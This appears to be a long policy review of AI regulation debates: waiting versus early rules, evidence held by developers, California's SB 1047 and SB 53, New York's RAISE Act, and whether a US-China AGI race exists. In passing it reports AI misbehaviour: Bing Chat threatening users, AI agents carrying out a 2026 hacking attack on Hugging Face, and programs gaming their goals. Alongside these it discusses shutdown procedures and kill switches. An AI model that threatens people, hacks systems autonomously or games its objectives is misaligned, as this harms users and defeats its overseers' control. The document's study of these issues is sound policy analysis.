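The case for waiting is good for harms that society can absorb and learn from, but its main weakness is that it gets steadily worse as the first harm gets larger. If the harm can't be undone, H has to include all the losses that follow, which a later rule will not recover. Waiting makes sense for most of the harms that Rinehart discusses, such as biased advertising and consumer fraud, but probably not for a pandemic started with the help of AI.

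The example also assumes that the rule costs the same in either period, but Collingridge's dilemma suggests that it may cost more later. If the late rule costs 30, waiting is better only when H is below 20.

For extreme dangers, Rinehart argues that "detection is more important than prevention". In the example, perfect detection would reveal the danger before it did any damage, so H would be zero and the loss from waiting would be only 2. But he does not explain who would do the detecting, and developers hold most of the relevant information. A government that relies on early warnings may have to require companies to report them, as Biden's 2023 order did. Someone who takes Rinehart's argument seriously could oppose most AI rules and still support a reporting requirement.

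### Learning by releasing

In Rinehart's argument, the government learns about AI's harms by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks where that knowledge comes from. If people discover AI's harms only by using it, slowing its adoption also delays the discovery.

In his model, a planner decides how widely society should use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* per period. With probability µ, AI is harmful and full use also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Wider use makes the planner more likely to notice the harm in the first period: at half of full use the chance is one half, and at full use it is certain. If the planner can withdraw AI, full use in the first period has an expected value of:

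*b* − µ*d* + δ(1 − µ)*b*

Here δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The last term appears because the planner keeps AI only if it turns out to be safe.

In a two-period example, AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 0.3 probability of causing damage of 4 per period, and the second period has a weight of 0.9. A planner who ignored learning would not adopt AI, because the expected damage of 1.2 exceeds the benefit. But full adoption in the first period, at an expected loss of 0.2, reveals whether AI is harmful. The planner can then withdraw it if necessary, which makes the second period worth 0.63, so full adoption is worthwhile. If the planner can't withdraw AI, the expected loss occurs in both periods and comes to 0.38. Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimistic planner more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still want to use a little AI to learn.

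An earlier model, from Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), led to more cautious advice. They assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning" because researchers could find the harm without public use. In his version, there is no reason to release AI early just to learn about it.

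Which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. Testers can check in a laboratory whether a model finds security flaws, but they can't easily learn there how chatbots will change how students learn over several years. Gans's result is therefore a good argument against banning chatbots from schools until researchers understand their effects, but a poor one against testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities before release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) combines the two approaches. In its model, a regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. This works in the model, but the regulator needs the power to keep a product off the market, which Cochrane opposes.

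Gans is thinking mostly of job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he associates fears of catastrophe more with AGI than with current systems. He also doubts that AI will be easy to withdraw. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style article, he says that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be hard to reverse, and he recommends small experiments instead of a pause. This puts AI among the cases where his argument for speed is weaker.

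### Whether anyone knows the probability

The worked example treated 0.2 as a measured probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can supply such a number for human extinction caused by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor regard estimates of AI extinction risk as guesses, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", because neither method works for AI.

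Their best evidence is a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among specialist forecasters, and few people changed their minds. In the example above, with a rule that costs 10, waiting would be better if the harm were below about 320 using the experts' estimate, or below about 2,600 using the forecasters'. Extinction would be so much worse than either that acting would be better at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else.

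Forecasters' track records do not help much either. Suppose a forecaster is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1 percent, so she would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show, under a common scoring rule, that she was worse than a forecaster without this flaw.

They conclude from this that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They still favour policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that they can't be confident about that last claim if the risk is so uncertain, and that good policies should also hold up if the risk is high.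 The reader is right, and the second point is especially awkward for them because a policy chosen to be useful at negligible risk may be far too weak if the risk is 10 percent.

Tokson (2024), a law professor at the University of Utah, replied on the legal site Lawfare in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He objects that his opponents' principle of legitimacy would strike down a huge amount of existing law, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many regulations. He points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities, though he concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these. When a technology poses a real chance of catastrophe, he recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a strategy known as "maximin".

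He also thinks that experts can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that it then destroys us. There is some evidence for each part, such as AI's superhuman skill at chess, programs that found unintended ways to meet their goals, and the many species that humans have driven to extinction. But multiplication compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three probabilities could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. That range is about as wide as the disagreement Narayanan and Kapoor complain about.

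Tokson argues more convincingly that a government does not always need a precise number. Either a 0.1 percent or a 12.5 percent chance of extinction would justify some expense. The exact figure matters for a policy as costly as halting AI development, but much less for requiring a developer to report its test results. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence of catastrophic risk, but argues that analysts can handle uncertainty in ways other than asking experts for a probability.

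### Rules can be irreversible too

Winter and Bullock argue that both regulating and waiting could end in catastrophe. AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and if democracies restrict their research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue theirs. The worst outcome of regulating may therefore be as bad as the worst outcome of waiting, in which case Tokson's maximin rule doesn't favor either choice.

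A government may also be unable to undo a bad rule, and any deaths the rule causes are as permanent as those an unregulated technology might cause. Cochrane says vague fears deprived the world of a generation of nuclear power and Europe of a generation of genetically modified crops. Winter and Bullock, who are more open to regulation, think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power would have prevented.

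Suppose, in the worked example, that the government cannot repeal the rule, and that if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the rule costs society another 30 in lost progress. Acting now then has an expected cost of 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 34, so waiting is better whenever H is below 160, rather than only when it is below 40. This is the best reply to Tokson, and it makes a large difference for moderate harms, but if H is 200, acting now still has the lower expected cost.

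Some AI rules have been easy to repeal, such as Biden's 2023 executive order, which lasted about fifteen months. Laws that create an agency and protect established companies last longer, and it took decades to deregulate American airlines and telephones. Legislators can write an expiry date into a law, which limits how long a mistaken rule does harm while keeping its protection until then. Countries that once refused to build nuclear reactors can also still build them, though late and at great expense, whereas human extinction would be irreversible.

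Winter and Bullock take option value as seriously as Rinehart does, but they think the option is worthless if the government can't use it. They would avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate: hiring experts, protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report on their models. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality* page, this preparation will take years, so it can't wait until dangerous systems exist. Bullock (2026) concedes that a libertarian may expect agencies to invent reasons to use their new powers. He cannot rule that out, or promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

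## The case for making rules before a crisis

People who would rather make AI rules before a crisis doubt that a government will learn much by waiting, as Rinehart and Cochrane advise it to do. In this debate, a crisis is a serious public harm or a near miss that people trace to AI and that forces governments to respond.

Advocates of making rules before a crisis give three reasons. Strong proof of a new kind of harm seldom exists before the harm happens, so a government that insists on proof will usually do nothing. AI companies hold most of the evidence that does exist and often have reasons to keep it to themselves. Finally, the first disaster may do too much damage for governments to wait and learn from it.

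### Who holds the evidence

AI researchers Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make this case in the most detail in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They don't object to evidence, but they criticize officials for waiting for more of it before making rules that would produce it.

One of the paper's examples is Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it, so outside researchers could not learn which decisions had led to it. Legal advice can make companies even less open. The paper quotes guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit, and a company that follows this advice will have fewer records of danger.

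California's lawsuit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face contains a more serious example, if its allegations are true. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A legislator who simply waits for evidence, without the subpoenas an attorney general can issue, is much less likely to get it.

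Published research depends on the industry too. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers, which found that the papers mentioned performance far more often than ethics or users' rights. They infer that the field will produce more evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. That is plausible for harms that no company wants to study, but less so for catastrophic risks, which AI companies discuss often. Cochrane even suspects that companies want regulation to keep out rivals. Whether the bias is towards benefits or risks, a government without its own information has to rely on what interested parties publish.

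The third step, that the first disaster may be too large, is harder to support with evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) adds that geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt although it had been quiet for over a century. Both examples show that a clean record can mislead, but they are warnings that came true, chosen with hindsight, and Cochrane could cite the fears that held back nuclear power in reply. Such cases also don't show how large the first AI disaster will be.

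### Industries that asked for more research

Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Drawing on *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, they describe a common pattern in which an industry promotes biased research that casts doubt on a danger, then tells the public there is too little evidence to act.

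One paper shows how alike arguments for waiting sound by printing three statements, with the topic removed, for readers to guess who made them. A cancer doctor made one about tobacco to Congress in 1965. Fred Singer made another in 1990, arguing against action on climate change. The third comes from a 2024 letter by Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing an AI safety bill in California. The letter also warned about American competitiveness, so it argued both for waiting and for protecting the American lead.

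Similar wording doesn't make the AI sceptics wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for proof that largely existed. There is no comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. The ozone dispute is a better parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it.

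The tobacco case is more useful as evidence of how companies behave. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign to delay action on smoking. He later broke with the company and wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues find a milder conflict of interest in AI policy. A prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had business ties that the article did not list. A later note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

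### Fifteen ways to collect evidence

The paper's practical proposal depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those would reduce the uncertainty.

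They list 15 objectives, nine of which require developers to document something. These five show the range:

- **Model registration:** developers tell the government about each frontier system, including those they use only internally.
- **Independent risk assessment:** an outside body tests the system and reports what access it had, how it tested and what it found.
- **Shutdown procedures:** developers state whether they have a way to turn the system off, and what it is. The objective does not require them to have one.
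- **Incident reporting:** developers report substantial incidents promptly.
- **Comparison in court:** judges may compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, so a company that does less than its peers runs a legal risk.

The paper checked seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. The European Union fully met nine objectives, and China and South Korea met three each. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each fully met one, the objective of having an AI governance institute. Brazil had only proposals. None of the seven let courts compare documents, and none fully required independent assessment. US states have since filled some of the gaps.

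The paper predicts that developers will call the list burdensome. It replies that large companies have already promised to do the most demanding items, and that the worst result of a badly drawn registration rule is some unnecessary paperwork. To the worry that reporting will lead to tighter rules later, it answers that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. This is a good answer only if officials read the reports fairly.

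### Three meanings of acting early

Acting early can mean at least three things. A government can gather information by requiring developers to report on their models, tests and accidents. It can prepare emergency powers by passing the laws, hiring the staff and requiring the technical controls it would need to stop a dangerous model, but using those powers only if a danger specified in advance appears. Or it can restrict development now by forbidding companies to train or release some models until they meet a condition.

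Most objections to early rules are objections to restricting development. Cochrane is surely right that a regulator in 1910 could not have written the rules for a Boeing 737, but one could have required crash reports, which would have helped whoever wrote the rules later. Incident reports would also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test of being useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible, because they would reveal ordinary security failures. People who want to secure the lead before making rules worry about delay, but filing a report two weeks after an accident does not hold up the next model.

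Pre-release review is harder to classify because it gathers information but also restricts release if the developer has to wait for the results. The dispute over a 90-day window is therefore substantive.

Emergency powers impose little burden while nobody uses them. People can support them without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. They only have to agree on what would justify using the powers, though that may also be difficult. Cochrane's fear of censorship applies here too, and requiring a narrow legal trigger and a judge's approval would reduce that risk but not remove it.

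Reporting requirements alone don't give a government the power to act on what it learns. A company could report that its model could help someone start a pandemic, and no official would be able to stop the release. Reporting is enough for someone who wants early rules because evidence is scarce, but the fear of an unrecoverable first disaster also calls for emergency powers and gives some reason to consider restrictions. The option-value calculation supports these stronger measures too, since waiting becomes a worse choice as the first harm grows.

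### California's veto and the laws that followed

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to shut those models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Wiener stressed that the bill covered only companies spending more than $100 million to train a model or $10 million to fine-tune one, West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

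Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting.

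Newsom's point about size is fair, and a threshold can also become outdated as models change. Casper and colleagues reply that until governments can evaluate models well themselves, cost and computing power may be the only workable thresholds. They also think a bad threshold does much less damage in a reporting rule than in a ban. Newsom himself wrote, "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," and promised to work on another approach.

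Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. A California State Assembly analysis describes the resulting bill, SB 53, as a narrower, "light-touch" measure that relies on transparency. He signed it exactly a year after the veto. Brookings, a think tank, says the law starts with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation, which is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend.

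The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same number as in Biden's 2023 order. The European Union's threshold for its stricter duties is ten times lower, as DLA Piper (2025) notes. Any developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also:

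- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property in one incident, and comply with it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and say how far outsiders took part;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

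New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that New York gives its regulator broad power to write further rules, which California does not. New York also requires large developers to register and pay for the office that oversees them.

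| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to fine-tune one | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| **Main duties** | Safety plans, safeguards and a way to shut models down | Published frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | Same as SB 53, plus registration |
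| **Deadline for incident reports** | Not compared here | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| **Maximum penalty** | Liability for harm or imminent threats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Status in December 2026** | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

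Both laws largely avoid the usual objection that regulation burdens small firms. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under either law. In California, a frontier developer below the revenue line has only the lighter duties and is exempt from the law's financial penalties. For a company above the line, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, which may be too small to change its behaviour.

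Established companies did influence these laws, but mostly by weakening them, which suggests they did not want the rules as a barrier against competitors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California's lawmakers diluted SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Late changes lowered the bill's maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. In New York, amendments cut penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

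Together the two laws cover several of the objectives that the United States lacked in February 2025, including risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures and incident reports. SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections, but only for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so outside researchers will mostly have to use anonymized annual summaries. Federal law could override all of these provisions.

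### What the first year showed

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a voluntary commitment can now break the law. In an early dispute over the law, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of doing this when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it (Nolan 2026, Fortune). This approach means the state doesn't have to write technical standards that would soon be out of date, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

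SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack in July, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. An earlier version was broader, but according to the Assembly's analysis, late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

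The legislators had foreseen the danger, since the law's opening findings name both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. But they didn't require a company to report an incident unless someone had been hurt. Critics of early regulation could cite this as another rule that missed its target, although the gap comes from using part of the wait-for-harm approach in an early law. New York copied the definition, so its law would probably miss a similar attack.

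The attack also gives Cochrane some support, because it was a serious failure that taught people a lot and apparently injured nobody. But the public learned about it largely because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and fifteen states later joined in demanding more information, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

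In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to extend it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI if they eventually applied to smaller developers. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it was calling for fewer state rules.

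The objection about cost is stronger here than against reporting. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues are probably right that registration costs very little, but a duty to monitor every training run is also process regulation, and it is expensive. Keeping the revenue threshold would spare small firms but would not address the fear that the delay will help China.

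Both states have since moved beyond gathering information. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Three days later Hochul said New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", an emergency power. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported her remark and said the state's AI office had found its first full-time employee almost six months after she signed the amended law. A state that started hiring only after a disaster could expect a similar delay.

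## The case that there is no race of the kind described

The lead-first argument rests on the premise that rival states are competing to build the most capable AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that premise and still want pre-release review, but other critics think the premise is wrong. If China is not trying to reach AGI first, testing an American model for three months is much less likely to give China a permanent victory.

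People use the phrase "AI race" for at least three different things:

- AI companies compete for customers, researchers and the best model.
- States compete for the economic and military advantages that AI brings.
- The United States and China are sprinting to build AGI, because the winner would dominate the other permanently.

Hardly anyone denies that companies and states compete. Zhang (2026), writing shortly before the Beijing summit, described both governments as fighting over chips, models, supply chains and standards. Critics of the race framing mostly agree, but they deny that there is a sprint to AGI. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI, call rivalry between the two countries inevitable for now. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, denied that there was an arms race but warned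 that military competition in AI was dangerous. Even Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, grant that an American lead is worth having, as it would be in any other global industry.

### A race without a finish line

The criticism is almost as old as the race talk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) four months after China published its 2017 plan. They separated the risks of describing AI as a race from those of running one, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration. At the time, they thought the race talk partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and states announcing ambitious goals.

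By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had become more critical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* at length. He writes in the essay that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he finds the strong version of the race story almost only in the West. He thinks the race to AGI is real but is mostly between American companies.

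Ó hÉigeartaigh takes AGI seriously and considers it plausible that AI will at some point become good enough at AI research for the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely. Yet he sees no sign that China is racing for that advantage. His position is harder for advocates of the race to answer than a sceptic's would be, because he accepts that there may be something to win.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson question what it would mean to win an AI race. The space race ended when someone stood on the Moon, but AI has no comparable endpoint. A country that got ahead could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They argue that officials who mean this by "winning" should say so.

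They also think that speeding up can help the rival. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Companies can also train a model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies distilled its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

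Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last. Rivals have spent decades failing to match the best chip-making machines and stealth aircraft, because copying those takes factories and manufacturing skill as well as ideas. Arbel and Tokson also accept that a small lead might grow very quickly if AI learns to improve itself. They doubt this will happen, arguing that returns usually diminish and that electricity and hardware will hold progress back. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they point out that AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, which may be an early stage of AI improving itself.

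Most of this counts against the second premise, that the winner gains a lasting advantage. Two countries can race for a prize that turns out to be worth little, so Arbel and Tokson give reasons not to race but don't show that there is no race. Whether there is one depends on what China is doing.

### China's aims

The critics' best evidence is the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the most comprehensive blueprint for China's AI strategy. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Like China's Internet+ policy of 2015, it is meant to get industries to adopt a technology, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 90 percent target that Cruz cited as a reason to hurry apparently comes from this initiative.

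In its 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording for a country said to be in a race. The Chinese term, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", is also less dramatic than the English one. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. People who think of a technology this way want to spread it as widely as possible and have less reason to care about being first by a few months.

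Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and see current methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and the researchers found no sign of a large state project to build it.

Official documents are limited evidence, because a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to disclose it in a five-year plan. Computing power is harder to hide. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise it, which a serious state-led effort would need. This is good evidence against a state-led Chinese AGI project, but it doesn't rule out a race by Chinese companies. Private companies also own most of the computing power in America, where companies are trying to build AGI.

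The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive calls it the company's primary objective. Transformer replies that these companies spend a fraction of what Western labs do, giving the example that Zhipu raised about $2 billion in funding rounds and a share offering, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair because Zhipu is a start-up, while Alibaba is one of China's largest companies.

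Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think an AI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Critics treat these doubts as a sign that China is not in the American race. But Zhu runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, so he evidently wants to reach AGI and expects to get there by another route. If he is right about the route, Americans may be measuring the wrong things to judge who is ahead.

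Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. She sees adoption as a strategy that suits China's industrial strengths. Supporters of export controls could accept this explanation for China's restraint and claim credit for it, since they set out to leave Chinese labs short of chips. Her explanation also suggests that China might behave differently if it had plenty of chips.

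Other evidence suggests that the Chinese government takes AI very seriously, but doesn't show that it wants AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite Bank of China's announcement of a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics, and a Reuters report that officials told leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that Americans might detain these people or press them for confidential information. Governments do not usually take such precautions to protect what ordinary software developers know.

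Evidence about military AI is patchier. Mark Kennedy, a former congressman, asserted in the speech *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (2025) that China's policy of merging civilian and military technology was fuelling an AI-powered build-up. If the claim is true, it shows that China wants a stronger army, which is the kind of state rivalry most critics accept. On the American side, Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins".

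In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China was still not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", though they cited an NBC News report from a year earlier that people in China had begun to discuss superintelligence. The dialogue with Washington that Bessent described in November is consistent with their finding. Chinese officials who agree to discuss tests for the most advanced models presumably think such models matter, but a country can want to talk about superintelligence without trying to build it before anyone else does.

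The American government's behaviour is inconsistent too. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Yet the White House later made an exception to the chip controls for Nvidia's H200, which would make little sense if the country were racing for permanent dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which shares two of its authors with the triple-risk paper, concluded that no such race was under way, although some people seemed to believe that it had started.

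### Who spread the story

To explain why so many Americans believe that China is sprinting, the critics point to companies that benefit from the belief. Transformer's history, which draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim and two others, takes an early example from a New Yorker report about Sam Altman. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

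Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, at a hearing after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when Facebook had good reason to fear new privacy rules. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. Defence contractors cited the same threat to ask for spending rather than to resist rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

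The argument entered debates over state law in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom vetoed, which warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

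OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. The company cites competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, to have the government use more AI, and to loosen copyright limits on training data. The connection is plausible for data centres, but someone who fears a Chinese victory could reasonably ask how much the outcome depends on copyright law.

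Companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC (a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums) called Leading the Future. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own. The AI Now Institute calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it earns them the patronage of their own government and potentially of others.

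This history shows that companies used the story and profited from it, but it is weaker evidence that they created it. China's 2017 plan called AI a focus of international competition, and CSET saw foreign-policy writing harden years before that. Senior Biden officials also seem to have believed the story. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that their background conversations with these officials always came back to China. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, offers a broader explanation in the essay collection behind the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). He argues that domestic pressures can lock states into a competition as much as any real need abroad.

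Companies have also used the same story to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter export controls so that America wins, and Nvidia opposes them for the same reason. At most one of them can be right about chips, and since both have money at stake, their motives can't be used to decide which. Similarly, Zuckerberg could have been protecting Facebook and still have been correct about Chinese competition. The lobbying is a good reason to check a company's claims about China against other evidence, as the critics have done with the AI+ Initiative.

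The critics have ties of their own, which Transformer discloses. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation also funds the centre that employs the article's author, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close links with Anthropic. It funded CSET and RAND as well, two of the institutions that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's approach to China, so the article is not simply defending its funder's past positions. A bigger problem is that the case rests on fewer independent investigations than the number of publications suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the essay in The Wire China and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on him.

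### Whether belief in a race can start one

Many critics think the story of a race is dangerous because it could come true. In Arbel and Tokson's account, American officials who believe that China is racing will restrict its access to chips and spend more on military AI. Chinese officials will see this as preparation for an attack on their position and respond in kind, which Americans will take as proof that they were right. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each side acts to protect itself and both end up less safe.

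The same warning is central to the Cambridge essays. Verity Harding, who directs the university's AI and geopolitics project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She thinks competition between nations is inevitable, but that leaders who believe in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or help anyone else. In another essay, the economist Diane Coyle says the metaphor also harms middle powers, because it makes their interest in AI look like choosing a side.

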